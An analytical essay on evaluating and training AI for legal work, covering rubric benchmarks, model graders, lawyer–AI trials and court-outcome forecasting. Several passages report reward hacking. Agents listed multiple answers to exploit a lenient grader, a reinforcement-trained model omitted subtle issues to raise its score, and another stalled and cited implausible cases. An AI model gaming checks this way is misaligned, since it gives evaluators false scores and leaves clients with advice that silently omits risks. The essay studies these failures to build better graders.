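For the severance question, a rubric might give 10 points for raising the age rule, 8 for asking about recent complaints, 6 for explaining what a release does and 4 for suggesting a counteroffer. It might subtract 8 for telling her that she must sign by Friday. An answer that explains the release, suggests a counteroffer and tells her to sign by Friday scores (6 + 4 − 8)/28, or about 0.07. In November 2025, the best models averaged 0.50 on all the legal questions and 0.37 on the hardest 250.

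Mercor, another company that sells training data, runs a test called APEX. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes its 100 law cases, each with about five source documents and 14 criteria. The score is the unweighted share of criteria met. GPT-5 led with 77.9%, and models did better in law than in banking, consulting or medicine. The cases come with detailed instructions and the relevant documents, so they are closer to an assignment from a senior lawyer than to a message from a worried client.

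Mercor also tests AI agents, which can search files and use software, on corporate law tasks with exact answers. In one example from Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, the agent has to calculate two companies' maximum liability for an oil spill, and one criterion requires the figure $56,709,300. These tasks are a useful comparison because they are legal work, but their answers are much easier to check than advice.

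### Are current models still weak?

| Test | Earlier best score | Best score in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, all legal questions | 50 (November 2025) | 61.6 (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| APEX, law | 77.9% (GPT-5, November 2025) | 78.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| APEX-Agents, corporate law, average share of criteria met | 54.8% (February 2026) | 88.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The top APEX score has risen by only 0.8 points. GPT-5 still comes second in Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) with 76.6%, which is 1.3 points below its own score a year earlier, so the rise at the top could easily be noise.

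PRBench results look more encouraging, but nearly all the improvement comes from Meta's Muse models. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 scores 49.0 and GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, scores 48.4. Meta owns just under half of Scale AI, and any developer could have trained on the public questions and rubrics, but neither fact shows that Meta did. Scale AI has kept a set of questions private to detect such training, and results on that set would be more convincing.

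Agents have improved far more on the tasks with exact answers. In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that the best agent in corporate law met every criterion on 26.6% of tasks. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra did so on 73.4%. In a smaller comparison, the legal software company Legora found that Astra improved on the previous model by nearly 40% on a task involving financial statements, but by about 3% on average across Legora's legal tasks, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

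The verifiability explanation predicts this pattern, but it could have other causes. Agents have become better at handling files in every field, and a score of 78% leaves less room for improvement than one of 55%. Mercor also revised its agent tasks in September, and *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) says that the clearer instructions raised scores overall.

The best models now meet most of the criteria that practicing lawyers set, so they are no longer "weak", at least on questions that already contain most of the relevant facts. They still leave out a good deal. It is hard to say how much that matters, because neither company publishes a lawyer's score on the same questions. Mercor asserts that senior partners do better but gives no figures.

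### Why clients' preferences are a poor check

Asking clients which advice they prefer would be much cheaper. Eike Schneiders and colleagues did something close to this in *Objection Overruled!* (2025), which reports three experiments with 288 people in total. In the first two, participants who didn't know who had written the legal advice were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. In the third, participants did better than chance at telling the two kinds of advice apart.

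The model's advice may have been better, but these experiments can't establish that. The employee in the example can judge whether an answer is clear and sympathetic, but she can't notice that it leaves out the 21-day rule, because she doesn't know the rule, which is why she needs advice. Training on such preferences would mostly teach the model to sound helpful, and collecting more of them wouldn't fix this, because most clients would miss the same omissions.

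Preferences are better evidence when they come from professionals. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, experts in 44 occupations, including law, say whether they prefer a model's work or a human professional's, and explain why in writing. This gives GDPval the human comparison that PRBench and APEX lack. However, the experts also respond to style and formatting. The public part has 220 tasks, or about five per occupation, which is too few to show much about law. An overall score across all 44 occupations shows even less.

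### Giving a model text or rewarding it

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* provides the most direct comparison of the two explanations. It tests two ways of improving one small model, Gemma-3-4B, on the same legal task: giving it legal texts to read along with the question, and using reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

The model read the facts of a South Korean civil or administrative case, along with what the plaintiff wanted, and had to predict the court's order and explain its reasoning. This differs from advising a client, but both require finding the issues. In one case, a family sued an insurance company after a man's death. The policy covered accidents, which had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether the cause was external depended on whether the man had choked or died of an existing illness.

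To grade the reasoning, the researchers had a language model turn each of about 24,000 judgments into a tree of issues like these, with the court's conclusion on each. An answer can score up to 10 points. It gets 5 for the right order. For each of the N issues below the order, it gets 2/N points for mentioning the issue (coverage) and another 3/N for also reaching the court's conclusion on it (correctness).

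Gemma-3-4B scored 4.02 on its own. Giving it ten retrieved statutes and precedents added about 0.4 points and improved the order, coverage and correctness. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model nearly seven times its size. The training made the orders and conclusions more accurate but reduced the number of issues the model covered.

This is surprising, because the reward gave points for coverage and took none away for mentioning an issue and getting it wrong. The researchers' explanation is that a mistake on a small issue often spoils the conclusion on the larger issue above it, and the arithmetic supports this. In a case with seven issues, mentioning one and getting it wrong adds 2/7, or about 0.29 points. The right order is worth 5 points, so if the mistake lowers the chance of getting the order right by 6 percentage points, the expected score drops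 by 0.30. The model can then score higher by leaving out subtle issues.

A model that does this would be a dangerous adviser, because the employee would get sound advice on the issues it covered and no warning about the ones it skipped.

This study gives some support to both explanations. More text and a reward both helped, and the reward improved the overall score more. But the loss of coverage counts against a simple version of the verifiability explanation. Coverage was about as easy to check as correctness, yet it got worse because the model could raise its score by saying less. So how a developer combines the checks matters as well as how reliable they are.

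One retrieval method found only about 4% of the authorities the courts had cited, yet it delivered between a third and two-thirds of the gain from supplying all of them. The researchers suspect that seeing some law, even the wrong law, prompts a model to use legal reasoning it already has. If so, a lack of text was not the model's main problem. Akyürek and colleagues got mixed results when they let larger models search the web. On the hardest legal questions, search raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26, apparently because Gemini relied on its sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

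The Korean experiment's results may not generalize far, because it covers one legal system and one training run. A larger model might handle subtle issues well enough not to avoid them. Retrieval also supplies text when the model answers, which is different from learning from a large amount of text in pretraining. Most importantly, the researchers left out cases on damages, shares of fault and compensation for suffering because judges have discretion over them, and those are the cases where answers are hardest to check reliably.

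### When the client leaves out the facts

Advice can also fail because the adviser doesn't know enough about the client, a cause that neither explanation covers. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, note that members of the public often describe their problems vaguely or incompletely. A model wouldn't know that the employee is 52, however much case law it was trained on. A lawyer who had to answer her message without asking questions would also miss the age rule, or could only mention it as a possibility.

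The main tests provide little evidence about this, because their designers removed much of the problem. Akyürek and colleagues wrote questions that a model could answer by reasoning alone and encouraged the lawyers to hint at the jurisdiction. In the roughly 30% of PRBench questions that are conversations, a different model wrote the earlier replies, and the model under test writes only the last one. It can earn credit for asking a good question, but it never gets an answer.

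Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Korean study, the models received facts that the researchers had drawn from the entire judgment, which is far more than any client provides. The best of 12 models, GPT-4.1, still scored only 5.71 out of 10. Some models failed to identify the issues that the facts raised, while others identified them and reasoned badly. (These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.)

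Bennett and colleagues provide better evidence that finding missing facts matters. Their revised agent tasks have one right answer, but the agent has to search emails and other files for some of the information it needs. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages on 93% of its runs, while Kimi K3 did so on only about 15%. Kimi K3's success rate on a task was almost 30 percentage points higher when it searched. These figures cover banking and consulting as well as law, and searching emails is easier than finding out what a client remembers. But they suggest that a model that is able to do a task can still fail because it didn't look for the information.

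Asking questions is a skill too, so the two explanations still apply to it. Lawyers' interviews with clients are confidential, so models have had little text to learn from. A developer could make the skill easy to check by writing a list of hidden facts, having another model play the client, and rewarding questions that bring out the facts. Outside law, HiL-Bench, a test on Scale Labs' site, already scores whether agents notice gaps in their information and ask about them. GPT-6 Astra scores 65 out of 100, and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 80.

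The same setup could show how much of the problem comes from missing facts. Researchers would give models and lawyers the employee's message in three versions: on its own, with a simulated client who answers questions, and with all the facts included. If models matched lawyers when given all the facts but fell behind when they had to ask for them, their main weakness would be interviewing rather than legal judgment.

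### How far to trust model graders

Language models assigned nearly all of these scores. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts grade answers to 101 tasks in law and finance, then compared their decisions with o4-mini's. Scale Labs reports that o4-mini agreed with the experts 80.2% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. A model can therefore replace a second expert for this grading. But if the two experts' mistakes were independent, each was wrong on about 11% of the criteria, so the experts' grades aren't very exact either.

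The lawyers in the Korean study agreed with each other much more closely, perhaps because they were comparing answers with a court's conclusions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two groups of lawyers scored 0.87. GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.62 and 0.74 for agreement with the lawyers, and the smallest Gemma model scored 0.20. When the models graded incorrectly, they were usually too generous, because they accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but not equivalent. Asking a separate question about each issue still produced more consistent grades than giving a single mark out of 10. That may help explain why GPT-4o was so generous to the failed Polish judgments.

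Models can also exploit a grader. In July 2026 Mercor's researchers found that agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The rubrics rewarded the right answer but didn't penalize the wrong ones. Bennett and colleagues built a new grader that gives such responses zero. That works for an oil spill calculation, but it would be a mistake for the severance question, where a careful adviser who doesn't know the client's age should explain what happens in either case. A grader for advice has to distinguish caution from guessing, and even human graders found that difficult in Mercor's much simpler tasks.

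Grading by models is probably good enough to show that one model covers many more issues than another, but not to rank models that differ by a point or two. It is least informative about the recommendation. Akyürek and colleagues asked for criteria on which most readers would agree, and in a separate check, experts accepted 93.9% of them. Using such criteria makes the grading more reliable, but it also favors points such as the 21-day rule over the employee's actual question, whether to sign.

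## Drafting and multi-document work graded by rubric

Much of a junior lawyer's work is reading a set of documents and writing a new one based on them, such as a memo on the risks in a folder of contracts or a motion based on a case file. This work can't be graded against an answer key, because two excellent memos may not share a single sentence. But an expert can list what any good memo would contain, and checking for one item on that list is far easier than judging the whole memo.

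### Turning a memo into a checklist

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe a typical task in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. A buyer plans to acquire the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. An AI agent receives a folder with eight important contracts and other papers, and has to write a memo on every clause that a change of control would trigger. The memo is graded on 57 yes-or-no criteria. One is whether it mentions that a license stops being exclusive after the sale. Others cover whether it adds up the total financial exposure and reconciles contracts that define "change of control" differently.

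The 57 criteria cover nine legal issues that the task's creators planted in the files. The rubric can be complete only because its writers knew what was there, whereas in a real acquisition nobody knows in advance how many problems the files contain.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned such checklists into training rewards. As in PRBench, a language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

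Training against a rubric with one criterion and a stored answer is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Adding more criteria lets the reward rank imperfect answers too. If the 57 criteria had equal weights, a memo that met 40 would score 0.70 and one that met 45 would score 0.79, so training would favor the second. If only a perfect memo earned a reward, both would score 0 and training would favor neither.

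Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this in medicine and science rather than law. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by sampling 16 answers to each question and having GPT-4o mini grade them against rubrics, most of which other models had written from reference answers. The trained model scored 35.9% on 1,000 medical questions with rubrics by physicians. Training scored 23.9% when the grader instead gave each answer a mark out of 10, and 31.7% when the grader could compare the answer with a reference. Training with the physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as with the models' rubrics.

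The trained model's score depended a lot on how the rubrics were written and applied. When models wrote them without reference answers, the rubrics were worse and the score fell to 32.0%. Using the same generic criteria for every question, such as whether the answer is concise, also worked less well. The best method showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark instead of adding up the criteria.

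Developers have since extended the idea. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones and got better results than with either alone.

Rubrics make the verifiability explanation harder to test. If experts can write a checklist for almost any task, anyone can say afterwards that AI improved at a task because the task had become checkable. The explanation is testable only if somebody specifies in advance which qualities a rubric can capture and predicts that models will improve more on those qualities than on the rest.

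### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Crestview task in May 2026 as part of its Legal Agent Benchmark. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria. The instructions average about fifty words, so the agent has to work out from the files what matters.

Harvey's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues defend it by arguing that a report with eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after closing. That is a good reason to fail a report that misses a risk, but the criteria also cover formatting, so an agent can fail a task for a formatting error alone.

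Three organizations have published results. Harvey published its own in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, followed in July with *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results as of November.

| | Harvey, 26 May | Artificial Analysis, 7 July | Vals AI, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
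| All-pass rate | 7.1% | 14.2% | 27.08% |
| Criteria met | Not given | 93.6% | 96.30% |
| Graders | Models from several families | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Software around the model | Harvey's | Its own, without Harvey's document tools | Harvey's, with fixes |

The three results aren't directly comparable, so the rise from 7% to 27% doesn't measure progress. The table lists some of the differences. Another is that, before Vals AI ran its test, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet. Under all-pass grading, a task with even one impossible criterion can't be passed, so if the 17 were all in different tasks, 14% of the 120 private tasks had previously been impossible to pass.

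The test setup can greatly affect scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.2% with Artificial Analysis in July, but the newer Fable 5.2 scored 5.00% on the Vals AI board in November. Differences between the tests are a more likely explanation than a decline in the model's ability. Comparisons within one board are safer. On the Vals AI board, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.08% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 16.25%.

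### Why so few perfect documents

An agent that meets 96.3% of the criteria but completes only 27% of the tasks may look inconsistent. In fact 27% is surprisingly high. The benchmark has about 60 criteria per task (75,000 divided by 1,250). If Gemini 4 Argon met each one with probability 0.963, and each failure were independent of the others, it would meet all 60 with probability

0.963^60 ≈ 0.10

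The same calculation for other models gives a similar gap. It assumes that the private tasks have about as many criteria as the public ones.

| Model | Criteria met | All-pass rate if failures were independent | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |

The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. Argon misses about 2.2 criteria per task on average, but 27% of its documents miss none, so the rest miss about three each.

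This could happen in at least two ways. Some tasks may be harder or have more criteria. Failures may also cluster around single issues. Harvey's rubric for the Crestview memo gives each issue between four and nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and what to do, so an agent that overlooks an issue fails every criterion for it. Clustered failures are worse for a client, who would be missing a whole risk rather than a few scattered details. The published scores don't show which cause is more common.

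Grading errors also limit how far the all-pass rate can rise. If graders wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a flawless document graded on 60 criteria would pass all of them about 55% of the time (0.99^60). Mistakes in the agent's favor would raise the rate. None of the three organizations reports how lawyers would score on these tasks, so it is unclear how far 27% is from good human work.

### An unexpected ranking

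Models rank quite differently on the Vals AI board than on general capability rankings. GPT-6 Astra is 32nd of 44, with 7.08%. Meta's Muse Ember is second, with 25.00%, even though it cost only 12 cents per task, compared with more than $25 for Astra. But Astra led on Mercor's corporate law tasks.

Chance can't plausibly explain the 18-point gap between Ember and Astra. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for Ember and 2 for Astra. Argon's 2-point lead over Ember is small enough to be due to chance.

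One possible cause is that some developers trained on the public tasks, which Harvey published with their rubrics partly for that purpose. Scores on the private set would not reveal this, because practice on similar files and rubrics can improve results on new ones. The results don't show which developers trained on which data.

The software may matter too, because models learn to work with particular tools. Vals AI had to add a reminder for agents that stopped without declaring the task finished. Longer documents may also have an advantage, because an extra paragraph can meet another criterion and usually doesn't lower the score. Grader bias seems a less likely cause. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored models from their own families, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should have done better than they did.

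Training on this kind of task seems to work. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* reports that reinforcement learning and better surrounding software raised the share of criteria met by GLM-5.1, an open model, from 85.3% to 91.3%. On a task with 60 criteria, that means missing about five instead of nine. Harvey made its own model, Tenet, by training Kimi K3 on new tasks with the same structure as the benchmark's. Fireworks AI's *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long Horizon Legal Work* reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many private tasks as Kimi K3 and also improved on tests of AI agents that it had not seen in training.

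All these companies sell models or training, so independent confirmation would help. If the results hold up, they support the verifiability explanation, because an expert checklist made it possible to train models on a difficult task. The models may have learned mostly working habits. Fireworks AI says only that Tenet did not get significantly worse on tests of legal knowledge. In Harvey's May results, agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that never reviewed their drafts did 1.2 points worse. These differences are correlational, but they are large compared with a best score of 7.1%.

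The results by practice area give little support to the data-abundance explanation. If it were right, models should do better at litigation than at private-client work, because court filings are public and wills and family trusts mostly aren't. The five models that met the highest share of criteria averaged 95.3% in litigation and 95.7% in private-client work. However, each area has only a few tasks, and the agents received all the relevant files, which makes knowledge from pretraining less important.

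### Lawyers working with AI

In practice, a lawyer usually edits what a model drafts. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomized trial of AI assistance with legal work. Law students did realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders didn't know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

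*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) then tested two newer tools, also from 2024, with 127 students. The tools were o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine.

Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. The students also got more done in the same time on five tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130% in the published version of the study.

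The larger gains with o1-preview fit the idea that skill from checkable answers carries over to legal writing, while Vincent AI's gains fit the idea that legal text helps. But the tools mostly improved clarity, organization and professionalism, and the evidence that either made the work more accurate was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented items, compared with 3 for Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract the students drafted.

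A more recent trial gave some students AI at some stages of a longer assignment. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI to combine legal sources did 50% to 70% better on that part of the work than the others. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that they also did better at a later stage, after the researchers had taken the AI away. This suggests that they had understood the material better, rather than merely copying out a good summary.

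Stanford University (2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask about contract law, answered them, and then judged answers without knowing whether each came from a colleague or a model. The professors, who unlike clients could recognize a legal mistake, rated the models' answers far above their colleagues', and the models did about as well as the best professor.

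This is some of the better evidence for the data-abundance explanation. Textbooks and cases on contract law are plentiful, and many of the questions required judgment and had no single right answer. Still, a good answer to a student explains the competing arguments, a task that models should do well under the mixed view. It doesn't commit a client to one of those arguments, and it is much shorter than a brief or a deal memo.

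### Writing a brief

Briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court, can show in more detail which parts of drafting are difficult. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) collects briefs from US Supreme Court cases argued between 2017 and 2024. Each heading in such a brief states one step of the argument, so the table of contents outlines the whole argument.

The headings GPT-4o wrote after reading a section averaged 4.3 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the lawyers' own. It did equally well when the researchers removed a heading from the table of contents and marked the gap. The scores barely changed on briefs published after the models' training, so the models hadn't simply memorized the headings.

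The task became much harder when nobody marked the gap. Given 100 tables of contents, each with a heading removed, Llama 3.1 70B always reported that something was missing, but the test included no complete tables to show whether it would wrongly report a gap. It identified the right place in only 18 cases, and its headings for those scored 2.8 on average. Some of its other suggestions may have been reasonable, since an argument can have more than one gap. Specialized search programs also often failed to find the case that a lawyer had cited. The best program included it in the first five results 31.5% of the time.

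These results resemble the redlining results, where models also wrote acceptable language but were poor at choosing what to change. The amount of text doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the same briefs supplied both tasks. Checkability doesn't either, since a program can check the position of a missing heading more easily than anyone can rate its wording. But the models are from 2024, and newer ones might do much better.

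The grading is also open to question. The researchers hired human experts, but the experts often disagreed, and the researchers suspected some of them of using AI. They therefore used a model, o3-mini, to do the grading. One of the study's authors reviewed its marks and considered them fairer than the experts'.

### Checks that miss the point

A rubric can be easy to apply and still teach the wrong thing. Sahoo and Shenk's reward for citations, jargon and length was in effect a rubric with three bad criteria. The fall in accuracy is easier to understand as the share of questions the model answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were right:

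- before training: 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500
- after training: 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072

The model was right slightly more often when it did answer. But it answered only about 35 of the 320 questions, so the improvement could be chance, or the model may have answered only the easier ones. Nearly 90% of its citations were implausible, and many were slightly altered names of famous cases. Sahoo and Shenk prove that stalling is the best strategy whenever a reward scores surface features and doesn't penalize failing to answer. A developer could add a criterion that requires a definite conclusion, but on a contested question that would reward picking either side, even the weaker one.

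Heydari and Leowald propose a much stricter check, in which the law itself becomes a program. It would work as follows.

1. A language model translates a legal rule into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for legislation.
2. A small separate program, the kernel, checks the translation. For example, it can prove that no input will produce a deadline earlier than the event that starts the clock.
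3. The translation earns the full reward if it is well formed and also passes a set of tests, part of the reward if it is well formed but fails some of them, and nothing if it is malformed.

German deadlines suit this well. A one-month period that would end on 31 February ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day is a Sunday. But the kernel can't check whether the translation captured the right rule. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this, and they have not yet tested their design against ordinary legal AI.

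For contested questions, the kernel checks only the structure of the argument. American courts use five factors to help decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. In the proposed system, the model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a reason. The kernel checks that the model covers all five in the right order, but it can't judge whether growing a crop for one's own use is "economic". A model might well pass by marking every factor neutral, which would be another way of stalling.

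Heydari and Leowald expect the checkable part of law to grow, since every court decision settles a question that used to be open. But one of their own examples shows that a higher court can reject an answer that seemed settled. A federal appeals court treated an earlier case as settling that a dredge was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court then held that it was. A kernel that encoded the earlier case would have rewarded the answer the Supreme Court rejected.

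A strict check can also reject good legal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* re-examined a collection of questions about what contracts imply and found that many legally sound conclusions followed from the text only with unstated assumptions. Lawyers make such assumptions all the time, but a formal verifier would mark them as errors.

### Will the clause survive a dispute?

Even with a good rubric, a grader assesses a contract before it has been put to use. Suppose a supplier wants the right to end a contract if a competitor takes over its customer. The draft clause applies when "more than half of the Customer's voting shares change hands". It defines the event, sets a notice period and sets out what happens next, so it meets every criterion in the rubric.

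Two years later, a competitor buys the customer's parent company. The customer says the supplier has to keep performing because the parent still holds all the customer's shares. The supplier replies that the clause was obviously meant to cover this. A criterion about indirect sales would have exposed the problem, but only if the person who wrote the rubric had thought of it, and disputes often arise from events that nobody thought of.

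Real disputes can't supply many rewards either. Most clauses never cause a dispute, and when one does, the parties often settle in private. A developer could instead have a second model look for readings that defeat the client's purpose, and reward drafts that don't allow any. This would probably catch the parent-company problem. But someone would have to decide whether each reading was good enough to win in court, and competent lawyers would often disagree about that.

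Researchers could at least find out how much the rubrics miss. Published decisions quote many clauses that courts have interpreted. Lawyers could write rubrics for those clauses without knowing how the courts ruled, and researchers could then check whether the higher-scoring clauses had protected the party that wanted them. Most clauses in the sample would be unclear, because parties rarely take clear ones to court, but those are the clauses where a useful rubric should distinguish good drafting from bad.

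## Litigation strategy and the prediction of outcomes

Litigators have to forecast what the court will do and choose what to file, what to argue and when to settle. If the case reaches judgment, anyone can compare the forecast with the result. A choice is much harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened after a different one. A lawyer who drops a weak argument and wins can't know whether she would have won with it too.

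### A settlement that fails

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $1 million, the court will award all of it or nothing, and a trial would cost each side $150,000. The plaintiff's lawyer puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.85, and the defendant's lawyer puts it at 0.50.

- The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in 0.85 × $1,000,000 − $150,000 = $700,000, so she refuses anything less.
- The defendant expects a trial to cost 0.50 × $1,000,000 + $150,000 = $650,000, so he refuses to pay more.

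No sum satisfies both, so the case goes to trial. If both sides care only about expected money, this happens whenever

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > combined trial costs

Here the left side is $350,000 and the right side is $300,000. If both lawyers had put the chance at 0.70, any settlement between $550,000 and $850,000 would have been better for both parties than a trial.

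The verdict is only weak evidence of whose estimate was right. A win for the plaintiff is 1.7 times as likely on the plaintiff's estimate as on the defendant's, and a loss is 3.3 times as likely on the defendant's. Twenty similar cases would usually show which estimate was right, since the plaintiff's implies 17 wins and the defendant's implies 10, but few lawyers have twenty similar million-dollar cases.

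The verdict is an even worse guide to whether the plaintiff should have settled. Suppose her true chance of winning was 0.50. A trial was then worth $350,000 to her on average, so refusing $650,000 was a $300,000 mistake. But half the time she would win and keep $850,000 after costs, and her refusal would look wise. If a developer rewarded a model that had advised her to refuse because she won, the model would become more likely to give the same bad advice.

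### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with cases set for trial to name a minimum goal and estimate their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole. Experienced lawyers' estimates matched the actual success rates no more closely than other lawyers' did. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail didn't improve their estimates.

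Randall Kiser and colleagues (2008) studied 2,054 cases in which both sides had rejected a settlement proposal and gone on to trial or arbitration. They counted a rejection as an error if the party did no better than the proposal. By this measure, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants made an error. The average error cost defendants about $1.1 million and plaintiffs about $43,000.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026) cites both studies as evidence that lawyers often assess their own cases poorly. The first is better evidence for this than the second. In the $1 million example, if the case goes to trial, one side's refusal always counts as an error by Kiser's measure, even if both lawyers estimated the chances as well as anyone could. The two error rates add up to 85%, so the result fell between the two proposals in only about 15% of the cases. The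 difference in cost is more informative, because it suggests that defendants sometimes underestimate the risk of a very large award.

These studies set a fairly low standard for AI to beat. They also show that a model trained to imitate lawyers' forecasts would learn their overconfidence.

### Which disputes reach trial

George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) pointed out that the cases that go to trial are not a representative sample of disputes. When the outcome is clear, the two sides usually make similar estimates of it and settle to save the cost of a trial. Trials therefore tend to involve disputes near the line between winning and losing, where two sensible lawyers can disagree widely about the likely outcome.

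Suppose 80 of 100 disputes are clear and 20 are close, and 5% of the clear ones and half of the close ones go to trial. Courts then try 4 clear disputes and 10 close ones, so close disputes make up 71% of trials. A forecaster who correctly predicts 95% of clear disputes and 55% of close ones would correctly predict 87% of all disputes but only 66% of those tried. A low score on tried cases can therefore understate how useful a forecaster would be to an ordinary client.

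Priest and Klein also argued that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had equal stakes and forecast equally well. According to Lera and colleagues, later studies support the idea that trials are a selected sample, but they do not support a uniform 50% win rate.

This selection also causes a problem for training. A model trained on trials has few examples of cases in which a good lawyer would tell the client to give up, because most of those cases ended early. Better forecasts could make the shortage worse. If both sides in the $1 million case trusted the same forecaster, they would probably settle, leaving no verdict to check the forecast against.

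### Predicting the Supreme Court

Researchers have tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions for decades. Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) ran a contest between legal experts and an algorithm that used only six facts about each case, such as its subject and the appeals court it came from. The algorithm predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the experts 59%. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) covered nearly two centuries of decisions, using only earlier cases to predict later ones. Its program correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual justices' votes.

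Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reran these methods on the term that began in October 2024 and compared them with a new model. He built the model by training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information from the briefs, the lower court's decision and the oral argument. The table also includes FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

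| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Katz, Bommarito and Blackman's method | 68% | 75% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The Court mostly takes cases in which it suspects the lower court was wrong, so always guessing that it will reverse is a strong strategy. On the 56 test cases, the older method got one more right than that strategy, and Stiglitz's model got five more. The model got three or four more right than the human players, which could be luck. The players also had an advantage, because they could read commentary and wait until just before a decision, while the model's predictions were fixed after oral argument.

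The model correctly predicted fewer votes than the players did, but more winners. Feldman (2026), who writes about Supreme Court statistics, explains that a forecaster can get most of the votes in a case right and still miss the outcome by misjudging the pivotal justices.

The model correctly predicted only 7 of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld a decision, and only 1 of the 6 that were unanimous. Stiglitz suggests that it predicts "reverse" by default when it finds no strong signal in a case. It was also right about only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases, compared with 11 of 12 cases about judicial power.

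A forecaster's confidence matters as much as which side it picks, particularly for settlement. The Brier score measures this by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averaging over all forecasts, so lower is better. Stiglitz's model scored 0.17 on votes, while giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal would score about 0.23. Stiglitz compares the model with a weaker baseline, a forecaster who is always certain of reversal and scores 0.35, which makes the model's advantage look larger than it is.

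Stiglitz mentions another recent study, by Amit Haim and colleagues, that gave general-purpose language models instructions without training them on votes. The models predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly in the 2023 term, slightly below the human players. Stiglitz's training on thousands of recorded votes gave no clear advantage over this, though one would expect it to if checked outcomes were the main source of skill. However, the two studies cover different terms, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

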